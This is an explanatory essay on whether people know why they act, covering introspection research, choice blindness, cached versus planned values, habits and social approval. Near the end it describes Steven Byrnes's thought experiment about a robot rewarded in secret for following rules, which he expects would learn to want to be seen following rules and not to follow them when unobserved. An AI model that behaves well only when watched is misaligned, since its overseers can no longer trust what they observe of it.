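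The psychologists Smith and Miller argued in 1978 that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to their own mental processes. Another weakness is that each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers could estimate the spilled coffee's average effect but not its effect on any particular reader. The correlations in the table compare averages for five factors. If the coffee made one reader like the applicant less and another like the applicant more, and both reported this correctly, their answers would cancel out in the average.

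### What counts as a process?

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that no evidence could refute their claim as stated. Suppose a woman looking for a flat thinks "too noisy" and crosses one off her list. She can report the thought, and it seems to be part of how she decided. But Nisbett and Wilson could call it an intermediate result, like the uncle's surname, and say that the process lies behind it. If they do this with everything she can report, then she cannot report a process by definition. The psychologist Peter White, quoted at length in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), concluded that nobody had yet drawn a valid line between process and content and that the original claim was untestable.

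In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a verbal report depends on when and how the researcher asks for it. People who think aloud while they work on a problem mostly report what they are attending to at that moment. People who answer a general "why" question afterwards may have forgotten the relevant thought or never had one, and they tend to infer an answer instead. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's participants answered general "why" questions afterwards, although often within seconds of acting.

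Newell and Shanks set out similar requirements in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Researchers should ask promptly, with the original cues still available, and in a way that keeps the wish to look sensible from distorting the answers. They should also ask about the information that actually drove the decision. Newell and Shanks think the stocking study fails on this last point. Shoppers usually examined the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last, prefer it". Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the far right. Position affects only the order in which she looks at them. She decides by comparing quality, as she reports, but the researchers didn't ask whether she had compared the pairs in sequence. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes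 the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

This defence is about half right. It explains how a shopper could honestly cite quality and deny that position mattered. But if she followed this rule, she chose the last pair because it was *no worse* than the one before, so if she said it was better, she misdescribed her decision. She may also have had little to report, since no pair was better than any other. The experiment therefore shows how people answer when they have no good reason for their choice, and they may be more accurate when they have one.

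Newell and Shanks also distinguish a distant cause from the thought that prompts the decision now. Your mother may have told you as a child that spinach is full of iron. You have forgotten this, but you still believe that spinach is healthy, so you order it. You know why you ordered it, even though you don't know where the belief came from. The donor may likewise have started giving because someone she admired was watching, but give today because she believes the clinic treats sick people. She can then be right about why she gives now even if she is wrong about how it began. But if a wish for admiration still keeps her giving, she has left out one of her current motives.

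Newell and Shanks conclude more broadly that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that the evidence is only as good as the method of testing awareness, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much of it there is. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to critics, Shanks and Newell concede that people may construct some of what they report only after they have decided. A correct report therefore does not prove that the person had the reason in mind when she acted.

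*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent defence from philosophy, argues that sceptics have misidentified what the stocking study was about. On this view, introspection of a decision concerns the process of deciding, but the sceptics tested whether people knew the psychological causes of that process. The paper also argues that they mistook reasoning about oneself and looking back on a decision for introspection. A shopper who notices herself comparing two weaves may be introspecting well, even if she doesn't know what made her stop at the fourth pair.

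The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help the donor much. She wants to know whether her wish to help depends on a wish for pleasure or admiration. If introspection covers only the act of deciding, it could be entirely reliable and she still wouldn't know what her wish depends on.

Wilson later withdrew the strongest version of the claim. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he still held that people must infer the causes of responses that come from unconscious processes. But he accepted that he and Nisbett had been wrong about responses that come from conscious thought, and held that people have privileged access to the causes of those. People would therefore need to know which kind of response they were explaining before they knew how far to trust the explanation.

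### Reasons for choices that people had not made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to produce examples of confabulation, which researchers need for comparison with ordinary explanations. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one using a double-card trick, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

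Johansson and colleagues repeated the procedure with 80 people and analysed their explanations in 2006. Each participant saw fifteen pairs of faces for four seconds each and explained six of their choices. For three of those six, the experimenter had switched the chosen face for the other one. Participants detected 27.5% of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. One said "I like big eyes" and praised the woman's mouth. Another said the choice had been easier because the woman looked much more alive, and a third said the woman resembled a good friend.

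The researchers had expected people defending a face they had rejected to sound less engaged and less certain, and to give fewer details, than people explaining a real choice. In the first study, independent raters found no difference in any of these respects. In the second, the researchers compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of undetected switches. They counted how often various kinds of words occurred and used latent semantic analysis, which measures how similar texts are from the patterns in which their words occur together. They found very few differences.

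A participant who explains why she chose a face she actually rejected cannot be remembering her reasons, because she never made that choice. Yet her explanation sounds like one given for a real choice, so fluency and detail are not reasons to believe an explanation. The explanations of real choices might still have been accurate, since resembling a false explanation does not make them false.

The participant who said "I like big eyes" was mistaken about the reason for this choice, but may have correctly described a lasting preference. The rejected face could also have had big eyes. Participants saw the two unfamiliar faces for only four seconds, and little depended on which one they chose. Some may have forgotten which face they had picked.

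Moral opinions are a harder test because people expect them to last. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied the method to them in 2012. Participants marked how far they agreed with moral statements on a paper survey. The researchers then used a trick with the pages to replace some statements with their opposites, leaving the participants' marks in place. When the experimenter went over the answers with them, many participants argued for the opposite of what they had marked. *People confabulate with high confidence* reports that researchers have also extended choice blindness to economic decisions and political preferences, but it also cites evidence that people have reasonable access to what drives their decisions.

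The moral version of the experiment is more relevant to the donor than the version with faces, because she also considers her claim to care about the recipients settled. But a participant who sees her own mark next to a statement has quite good evidence that she agrees with it. She may think she misread it the first time, or she may have mixed views and find it easy to argue for either side. The experiment shows that people can sincerely defend a moral position they did not choose, but it is less clear how many of them had a firm opinion to begin with.

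### Weighing up homes and films

The older experiments mostly used influences that nobody would offer as a reason, such as an item's position on a table. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked whether people know how much they care about the factors they do consider. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, which differed in nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice. Afterwards, they reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. In another version, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their picks.

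The researchers worked out from the choices how much each attribute had really counted. In the standard model, each home has a value *x* for every attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each person has a weight *w* for how much that attribute matters to them. The person picks the home with the higher total:

V(home) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a woman choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else 0. One home scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and another scores 0.4 and 1.0. Their totals are 0.695 and 0.50, so she chooses the bigger home despite its worse kitchen. With enough choices like this, a researcher can estimate her weights without asking her, then compare them with the reasons she gives.

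Many people take shortcuts. They decide based on a single attribute, treat everything they care about as equally important, or note which home is better on each attribute but ignore by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models of these shortcuts too, and found that only 40% of participants used the standard method, which earlier studies had assumed everyone used. As Shanks and Newell acknowledge, a researcher who assumes the wrong model can conclude that people lack insight when they have described their decisions correctly.

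The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Reporting was easy for people who used only one attribute, such as size, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about which method they had used. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, against about 17% by chance.

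Morris and colleagues then ran a stricter version of the observer test. Nisbett and Bellows had given their observers only a summary of the situation. In the new test, each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that participant's weights and method more accurately. The observers still did worse than the participants themselves. Their average correlation for weights was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

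By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, this counts as evidence of awareness. It may not come from introspection, since participants could have drawn on memories of past choices or on private theories about what sort of person they are. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate than others, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in traits such as age and background. The researchers think introspection is the more likely explanation, but do not claim to have excluded the alternatives.

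The result surprised specialists. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics were the furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average. Specialists seem to have drawn a broader lesson from the older experiments than the evidence supported.

People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as introspective were not noticeably more accurate. The donor could therefore feel strongly that she knows her own mind and still be mistaken about why she acted.

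The task also favoured accurate self-reports. It presented the attributes in a table, so participants did not have to discover what might be influencing them, and they were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate about choices involving other people, where they can have a motive to remain ignorant of their biases or to hide them. Choosing between homes gives people little such motive. Researchers have since compared reported and fitted weights in language models too, which raises separate problems.

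### From one choice to a standing goal

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because people are good at identifying an influence when they are considering it as a reason, such as the size of a home. They often miss influences they would never think to count, such as where the stockings lie or how many other people can hear the seizure. A wish for admiration could influence the donor in either way. If she thinks about what her friends will say when she increases the payment, she may be able to report that their opinion matters. If the wish works only by making charity look attractive, she may sincerely leave it out, as the shoppers did with the position of the stockings.

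A person can be wrong about what caused a particular choice without being wrong about her goals. The shopper presumably knew she was trying to find the best stockings, but she was wrong about why this aim led her to the fourth pair. Someone who failed to help because other people were present may have been wrong about their influence but right that he cared about the person having the seizure. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that an individual may know whether he was pursuing a particular intention, and that an observer who does not know this can misjudge his behaviour as a result. So although Peter Carruthers uses such experiments to argue that people learn all their desires by self-interpretation, the experiments alone do not establish this.

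But people can know that they have an aim without knowing whether they have it for its own sake. A participant who correctly reports that she gave great weight to size has not said why she wants a large home. She may like the space, want her parents to stay, or want to impress visitors, and any of these could lead her to give size the same weight. Similarly, the donor may be right that the recipients' welfare counts heavily in her choice of charity, but not know whether it would count at all if nobody admired people who give.

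People's mistaken explanations of their actions tend to follow shared ideas about what would be a plausible reason. A donor who has given to charity every month for thirty years may explain every payment by the same idea of why people give. If so, she will give the same answer each time whether or not it is true, and her 360 matching answers are hardly better evidence than one. Repetition would help if her mistakes were random, because a reason that came up month after month would then probably be a real one.

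## How can the feeling attached to an act come apart from the act's purpose?

The donor has paid 360 times, and each time the payment felt right. She may have learned this feeling long ago, and it could persist after the reason for it is gone. She might still trust it more than her explanations, because she did not have to think it up. Learning theory, which studies how animals, people and machines learn from experience to choose better acts, distinguishes two ways of estimating how good an act is, only one of which involves considering the act's consequences at the time of choosing.

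### Two ways to value an act

A planned value is an estimate of how good an act is, calculated from its expected consequences. In Yudkowsky's example, the expected utility of penicillin is a planned value, and it changes as soon as he recalculates it with new information about the drug. Researchers also call this model-based value because it requires a model of what leads to what.

A cached value, or model-free value, is a stored estimate of how good an act is, learned from past reward and used without considering present consequences. Someone who relies on cached values compares those of the acts open to her and picks the act with the highest.

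Planning takes far more work than using cached values. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, points out that planning becomes impractical when each choice leads to many others. A driver who passes ten junctions with three exits each would have to compare 59,049 routes. If she has a cached value for each exit, she compares only three numbers at each junction.

The simplest rule for learning a cached value is:

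new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the donor's learning rate is 0.2, the cached value of giving starts at 0, and the thank-you letter she gets after each gift is worth 1 to her. Her first gift raises the cached value to 0.2. The second raises it by 0.2 × (1 − 0.2), to 0.36. After ten gifts it is about 0.89. In the earlier example, donating raised the recipients' chance of being better off from 0.2 to 0.8, so its planned value is 0.6 higher than that of not donating.

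She then learns that the charity achieves nothing. She keeps donating to it for five months, perhaps because she hasn't got round to choosing another.

| | Planned value | Cached value if the thanks stop | Cached value if the thanks continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ten gifts | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| On hearing the news | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| One gift later | 0 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Five gifts later | 0 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

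The news removes the planned value at once. It doesn't change the cached value, which the rule updates only when she gives and a reward does or doesn't follow. A charity that achieves nothing can still send letters, and if they keep coming, the cached value keeps rising.

Throughout this, she can keep saying "I give in order to help". The cached value is a single number with no record of what produced it. If her feeling comes from that number, examining the feeling won't show her that it ultimately comes from letters, or prompt her to change her explanation.

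The letters arrive weeks after the payment, so the rule needs an addition to explain why paying itself would feel good. Temporal difference learning counts the value of the next step as a reward. Once paying has a cached value of 0.89, opening the bank's website gains value because it leads to paying. The first time it does, the value of opening the website rises from 0 to 0.2 × 0.89, or about 0.18. Value can pass back through a long series of steps in this way, even if the learner never represents where the series ends.

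In the table, the donor plans for the recipients' sake. If her goal is instead to be admired, and her friends haven't heard the news, her planned value hardly changes either. So if giving still feels right after the news, either the feeling comes from a cached value or her goal was never the recipients' welfare. To find out which, someone could tell her that nobody will thank or admire her for giving again. If she was planning for admiration, the attraction should vanish when she believes this. If it comes from a cached value, it should fade only as she gives without reward.

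Cached values can explain why giving feels right to her only if people have such values, the values influence moral reactions, and the feeling of rightness reflects them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Rats that press for food they don't want

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for goal-directed action. The act must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the animal must want that result at the time. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson designed a test called outcome devaluation to check for this in rats.

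Experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then made the pellets unattractive, for example by following them with a drug that causes nausea or by letting the rats eat until they were full. When the rats could press the lever again, they got no pellets, so they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing brought. A rat that presses because it expects food and wants it should now press less.

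When rats no longer want the food that a lever delivers, they press it less if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was much longer. The rule for cached values predicts this persistence, because the experimenters changed the value of the food without letting the rats press the lever and be disappointed. According to *Sensory Processing in the Dorsolateral Striatum*, making the reward less predictable also turns goal-directed acts into habits.

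A rat that presses less shows fairly clearly that it connects the lever with the food, but one that keeps pressing is harder to interpret. It may have a habit, it may have been distracted, or the nausea may not have put it off the food enough. *Stimulus control of habits* warns that defining a habit by the absence of an effect means taking a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none.

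### People mostly stop

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried and failed five times to produce the same effect of long training in people. In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid electric shocks to the wrist. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants they had done so. On average, participants cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74% and to the other signal by only 2%. The longer training did not make them significantly less flexible.

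The next two experiments used loud noises and fictitious coins. In the coin experiment, participants heard that a stock market crash had made some currencies worthless and that they would now lose points by responding for those currencies. They did as well with signals they had practised 160 times as with those they had practised 32 times.

The last two repeated the procedure of a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, the only earlier study that had found the effect in people. Participants pressed buttons for two snacks on either one day or three, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. In the New York version, the three-day group had by then pressed about 8,600 times on average, and the one-day group about 1,900. Afterwards, the two groups showed a similar preference for the snack they still wanted.

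These failures do not show that people lack such habits. Participants in all five experiments kept responding to some extent for things that had lost their value. The training may also have been too short. A diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range from 18 to 254. Laboratory habits may also be weaker than everyday ones. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes a study in which making an "if this happens, I will do that" plan disrupted a response people had practised for five days in the laboratory, but did not stop people smoking.

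In the Amsterdam version of the snack experiment, de Wit and colleagues also asked participants how automatic their pressing had been. People who had trained for three days agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", yet they adjusted just as well when the snack lost its value. Only one of the four questions showed a clear difference, so this is weak evidence that an act can come to feel automatic while still depending on its purpose.

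Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success by running their experiment outside the laboratory. Participants played a game on their own phones, whenever they liked, in which they landed a spaceship and dug for gold worth real money. Each visit cost 1 unit of gold, and participants found 15 units on about one visit in three, for an average profit of 4 units per visit. On the third day for some participants and the tenth for others, they saw a message that their warehouse was full, and every visit for the rest of that day lost them 1 unit.

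On average, participants visited much less, but the drop was smaller after longer training. In the fitted model, visits fell to about 12% of the previous day's level in the short-training group, and to about 23% and 28% in the two long-training groups. After long training, participants seemed to fall into two groups, one that adapted and one that largely kept visiting. Other results from the same study make the effect of training less clear. When Gera and colleagues scored how well each participant adapted, the average score hardly differed between short and long training. Participants who relied more on cached values in a separate learning task also adapted better when the warehouse filled up, the opposite of what we would expect if cached values produce habits. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people's reliance on planning predicted how well they adapted, but their reliance on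 cached values did not.

There is better evidence for the learning process itself. In recordings from monkeys, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found dopamine neurons that at first fired when the animal received juice. Once a signal reliably came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and stopped responding to the juice, as temporal difference learning predicts. Brain imaging has found similar patterns in people, so people very probably learn cached values. It is less certain that these values often sustain an act after it stops serving its purpose, because in most of these experiments healthy adults who knew that a reward had become worthless largely stopped working for it. The donor has had thirty years of training, far longer than any laboratory experiment could last, but twelve payments a year is not much practice.

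### Harmless acts that feel bad

In 2012, Fiery Cushman, Kurt Gray, Allison Gaffey and Wendy Berry Mendes asked people to pretend to hurt someone. Participants smacked a baby doll against a table, for instance, or pointed a fake gun at an experimenter. They knew nobody would be harmed, but their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion. Their reaction was stronger when they performed the acts than when they watched someone else do them.

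If participants had reacted because the act made them picture a real injury, people who only watched should have reacted the same way. The researchers concluded that the aversion attaches to performing the act, not to any expected harm. Alternatively, swinging the doll oneself might make the imagined injury more vivid, or make people worry more about how they look. In either case, the participants reacted badly to acts they knew were harmless, much as the donor might feel good about a gift she knows is useless.

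### From aversion to moral judgement

Cushman proposed in 2013 that cached and planned values together explain why people judge two versions of the trolley problem differently. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Each act kills one person and saves five, but most people approve of flipping the switch and condemn pushing the man.

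Cushman argued that both approving of the push and condemning it involve feeling. Earlier theories had attributed approval to reasoning and condemnation to emotion. He objected that reasoning alone can establish only that five is more than one, and that to favour saving the five, a person also has to care about them. In his account, the two feelings differ in what they are attached to. Saving five lives has the higher planned value in both stories. Pushing people also has a negative cached value, because since childhood it has usually led to tears or punishment, whereas flipping a switch has no such history.

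Cushman thought cached values could also attach to more abstract acts, such as adopting the aim of harming someone. This would explain why people object to harm used as a means even when nobody pushes anyone. The footbridge plan works only if the trolley hits the man, while diverting the trolley would work even if nobody were on the side track.

Cushman and two colleagues later tested whether people's aversions predict their moral judgements. They asked people how upset they would feel performing harmless acts that look harmful, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and witnessing injuries they did not cause, such as a footballer breaking his leg. People who said the harmless acts would upset them more were also more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several. How upset they would feel about the injuries did not predict this judgement.

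Crockett published a similar theory in the same year and added a third system, the Pavlovian system. It produces reflexes, such as approaching a likely reward or holding back from a threat. A person can learn that a new thing is a threat, but the tendency to hold back is fixed. Crockett compares the three systems to experts who each vote for an act. In the footbridge story, planning favors pushing the man, but the cached value of pushing and the reflex to hold back at the thought of screams and blood both count against it.

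She also gives a different explanation of why people treat harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. When people think through the consequences of an act, they tend to stop when they reach something horrible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that saving five people is worth 5 and causing one death is worth −1, so someone who thinks either plan through values it at 4. When the death is a side effect, it lies on a separate branch of the reasoning from the rescue, so cutting off that branch leaves the 5. When the death is the means, the rescue comes after it on the same branch, so cutting the branch off at the death removes the rescue too and leaves 0.

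Crockett points to findings that fit her theory. Drugs that enhance the action of serotonin, a brain chemical linked to the expectation of harm, make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Stress has the same effect, and it seems to make people rely less on planning and more on cached values. However, the older theory, which contrasts emotion with reasoning, can also explain these findings.

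In her account, planning can also correct cached values. A person can imagine an act's result and learn from it much as she would from a real one. If the donor vividly pictures an idle clinic each time she thinks of paying, the cached value of giving may fall before she gives again. Picturing a grateful patient could raise it. The table therefore describes someone who hears the news and then stops thinking about it.

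### Ayars's objections

*Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) gives the most detailed criticism of Cushman's theory. Ayars first argues that people can find an act extremely unpleasant without thinking it wrong. For example, Sam has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers. By the learning rule, going to cafés should now have a very low value for him, and he may never enter one again, but he would hardly disapprove of other people who do. Ayars likewise assumes that the participants who smacked the doll did not think they were doing wrong.

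Something else must turn aversion into condemnation, and Ayars suggests that it is the recognition that the act breaks a moral rule. The rule might produce condemnation by itself, or it might also need a feeling, in which case cached values would still contribute. Ayars also points out that the study with the stage knife found only a correlation. People who take the rule against harming others very seriously may for that reason both condemn the push and dislike pretending to stab someone.

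Her next objection is that if people condemn the push because of what pushing has led to in their lives, people with different experiences should judge it differently. Boys use physical force more than girls and see more of it in games and on television. But in an online study of 8,778 people, men and women gave very similar answers to dilemmas of this kind. People from different cultures and levels of education also tend to agree, although they differ in how much violence they have encountered. Children condemn the push by age three. People object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole, though few of them can have seen anyone punished for that.

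Cushman could answer that a little experience is enough and that nearly every child gets it. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nearly everyone would then have much the same relevant experience. The direct test would be to compare people who differ only in their experience of force, or to change people's experience and see whether their judgements change too. Ayars knew of no evidence of either kind in 2016.

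She also doubts that cached values can explain the role of intention. Cushman compared the aim of harming a person, which usually turns out badly, with the aim of diverting a train, which does not. But someone who diverts the train also knows that it will kill a person, so Cushman needs to show that *intended* harm has led to worse outcomes in the past than harm that people foresee but don't intend. The victim is hurt either way, and punishment doesn't clearly distinguish the two, because a child who grabs a toy from the bottom of a pile, knowing the rest will fall and break, also gets told off.

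Cushman could instead say that the relevant kind of learning applies only to a person's aims, not to side effects. In a 2015 experiment, he and Adam Morris showed that people can learn values for aims such as "get to blue", not just for pressing a particular key. But participants both intended and foresaw getting to blue, so the result fits either view. Crockett's theory largely avoids this objection because it explains the role of intention by where people stop reasoning.

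Cached values may well contribute to some moral reactions, particularly the reluctance to harm someone with one's own hands. The evidence is moderate at best. It consists mainly of a bodily reaction to pretended harm and a correlation between two questionnaires, and neither shows that past reward or punishment produced anyone's moral judgement.

### Habits without values

A rival theory explains the overtrained rat without any stored value. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) presents a computational model in which a habit grows just because the animal repeats an act. The rat first presses the lever because it wants food. Each press makes it more likely to press again in the same box, until being in the box is enough to make it press. Amitai Shenhav says in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) that "repeating an action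 will lead you to do that more". In a related chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace the idea to William James and other early psychologists.

If we replace the reward in the donor's learning rule with 1 when she gives and 0 when she does something else, the result is the strength of a habit rather than an estimate of how good giving is. After ten gifts, each followed by thanks worth 1, the habit strength and the cached value are both 0.89. After five more gifts without thanks, the cached value is 0.29 but the habit strength is 0.96. We can't tell from her first ten gifts which theory is right, because every repetition also brought thanks.

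Miller and colleagues tested their theory by simulation, which shows that repetition could produce the patterns seen in animals, but not that it does. Other researchers agree that habits can run without a goal but think reward helps form them. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, for example, describes habits as repetitions of acts that often brought rewards in the past.

This disagreement affects how we explain the donor's feeling that paying is right. If Miller and colleagues are correct, a habit could keep her paying long after she had stopped caring, but it would contain no judgement, even an outdated one, that paying is good, so the feeling would need another source. She might mistake the ease of a familiar act for a sense that it is right, or she might simply believe that charity is good and feel pleased to act on that belief.

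### Wanting and liking

Everyday talk of reward also combines wanting and liking, which the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated. Wanting, in their sense, is the pull that makes an animal notice a thing and work for it. Liking is the pleasure of having it. They measured liking in rats by facial reactions, such as licking the lips at a sweet taste. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain would starve beside food unless someone fed them, yet they licked their lips at sugar as much as ever. Conversely, people addicted to a drug can crave it more and more while enjoying it no more, or even less.

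Wanting in this sense is also different from having a goal. *The Addict in Us all* contrasts cravings of this kind with a person's cognitive desires, and treats habit as a further problem. A woman may have resolved to give up a drug because she thinks that best, but still feel a strong craving for it, and also go out of habit to places where people sell it. Some philosophers nevertheless define desire by its role in reward learning.

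The pleasure hypothesis about the donor assumed that the pleasure she seeks is the pleasure she gets. But she could feel strongly drawn to making the payment and then enjoy it very little. Or she could enjoy each payment without feeling much drawn to it, so that she would not miss it if the bank stopped the payments by mistake. If she says only that giving "feels good", she could mean either the attraction or the enjoyment.

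Feeling that an act is right seems to be different from wanting to do it or enjoying it. A customer who walks back to a shop to return excess change may wish he could keep the money and find the walk tedious, yet still feel that he is doing the right thing.

### What the feeling of rightness reports

The idea that felt rightness reflects a cached value has some appeal. A stored number would explain why the feeling often comes quickly and without reasons, and why people can feel uneasy about a harmless act without being able to say what is wrong with it.

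But Ayars's café example also applies to learned attractions. Before the robbery, Sam's morning coffee presumably had a high cached value, built up over hundreds of pleasant visits, yet he would not have said that drinking it felt morally right. If a learned aversion needs something more to become a sense of wrongness, a learned attraction presumably also needs something more to become a sense of rightness. For the donor, the obvious candidate is her belief that people ought to help the sick. Her feeling could come from the belief, the cached value, or both, and it might feel the same to her in each case.

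None of the experiments described here both measured people's cached values and asked them how right an act felt. They measured the bodily reactions of participants who pretended to hurt someone, and asked those who answered questions about stage knives how upset they would be, but neither measure is the same as a sense of rightness. The claim that felt rightness reflects a cached value therefore has the least direct support of the three, although it is the one the donor would most like to settle.

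An experimenter could test what makes an act feel right by having people give to a charity repeatedly, varying how often it thanked them, and then telling them that the charity had achieved nothing. If the feeling follows cached value, it should last longer in people who had received more thanks, and fade with each gift once the thanks stopped. If it follows planned value, it should drop as soon as people believe the news. If it comes from a belief that giving is good whatever the result, it should hardly change.

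The donor can try a rough version of this test herself if she learns that the clinic has closed. If her next payment still feels right, the feeling did not depend on whether she was helping. If the feeling disappears at the news, it probably depended on her plans. Even then, she could have made those plans for the sake of the patients or for her own reputation as someone who helps them.

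## Does the sense of doing right follow what other people would admire?

Neuroscientists separated wanting from liking, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, adds approving. To approve of a motive or an act is to endorse it, as the customer does when he returns the excess change. A heroin addict can want the drug and enjoy it but wish he weren't addicted. A soup kitchen volunteer can approve of the work without looking forward to it or enjoying it.

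Alexander claims that when people talk about their goals, they are mostly talking about what they approve of. The goals they call hard are usually things they approve of but don't much want to do, such as learning Swahili. He thinks approval motivates people only weakly, by making them feel slightly better about themselves. This is enough to get someone to tell friends they are starting Swahili today, since they have little reason not to, but seldom enough to get them through months of studying vocabulary.

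Alexander was interested in how people might use this to manage themselves, but it also matters for self-reports. Stating a goal takes almost no effort. If approval governs effortless acts and stronger motives govern demanding ones, people will tend to name the goals they approve of, even when something else gets them to act. The donor could sincerely say "I want to help" because she approves of helping, but give money because of the warm feeling or her friends' good opinion. Alexander's examples don't explain why people approve of some of their motives and disown others.

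### A reward for being well thought of

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who theorises about the brain (not the philosopher Alex Byrne), proposed an explanation in 2025. He thinks the brain learns from reward, meaning a signal inside the brain rather than the food or praise that triggers it. Evolution has given people dozens of triggers for this signal, such as eating when hungry. Byrnes calls one of the proposed rewards Approval Reward.

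The sense of doing right begins with two people paying attention to each other. If someone you like or admire reacts well to you, you get a positive reward, and if they react badly, you get a negative one. The reward is larger the more important the person seems to you, and people you regard as enemies don't affect you this way. Byrnes thinks this is why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

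The next step is that imagining the reaction also produces some reward. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses spiders to explain why a brain might work like this. Evolution could build in a reaction to the sight of a spider, but no sense organ can detect one behind the sofa. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. So Byrnes supposes that the thought of a nearby spider is similar enough to the sight of one to set off the same signal. Similarly, someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets the reward then, just from thinking.

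This would change what happens to the donor when the thank-you letters stop. In the earlier calculation, the cached value of giving fell from 0.89 to 0.29 over the next five gifts. Suppose instead that she pictures a friend's admiration each time she gives, and that this is worth 0.5 to her (another invented number). After five gifts the cached value is 0.63, and it never falls below 0.5. A feeling she learned from praise could therefore continue after the praise stopped, as long as she kept imagining praise.

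Byrnes then discusses thoughts about oneself, such as picturing yourself as a person with an injured knee, especially from the outside, rather than just feeling the pain. He argues that people strongly associate these thoughts with how they look to others, so the thoughts feel good when people are doing something others would admire. He suspects that people turn to such thoughts for the small reward they bring, often without noticing, and guesses that they do this perhaps 10,000 times a day. His best example is his own habit of rereading his essays after someone important to him has praised them. He eventually decided that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

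The last step concerns endorsed desires, which a person wants to have and regards as her own. Byrnes thinks these are roughly the desires that seem good to the person when she thinks of herself as having them. If those thoughts feel good mainly when others would admire her for having the desire, she will mostly endorse the desires that her friends and idols admire.

Byrnes illustrates this with a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends admire solitary walks and find reading embarrassing, he will regard the walks as what he really wants and the reading as a lapse. When he skips a walk, he will say it was because his legs were sore and he is addicted to a silly book. If his friends instead admire the well-read and pity people who walk alone, he will say that restlessness kept him from reading. Byrnes expects this division to also predict where the man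 applies willpower, and which of the two desires he would remove if a drug or therapy could do it.

### Praise and praiseworthiness

Byrnes doesn't think that just any reward for good behaviour would have these effects. He imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be *noticed* following rules, rather than pride in following them, because what it does unobserved doesn't affect its reward. A person with Approval Reward is always observed, in a sense, because she knows what she is doing and can imagine what others would think of it. Byrnes bases this argument on how learning works and has not tested it on a robot.

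Adam Smith drew much the same contrast in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He wrote that people want to be praiseworthy as well as praised, which means they want to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. He thought a woman who wears make-up can take little satisfaction in compliments on her complexion. The robot would have only the desire for praise. Experimenters studying moral hypocrisy have tested which of the two desires moves people when they could appear good without being good.

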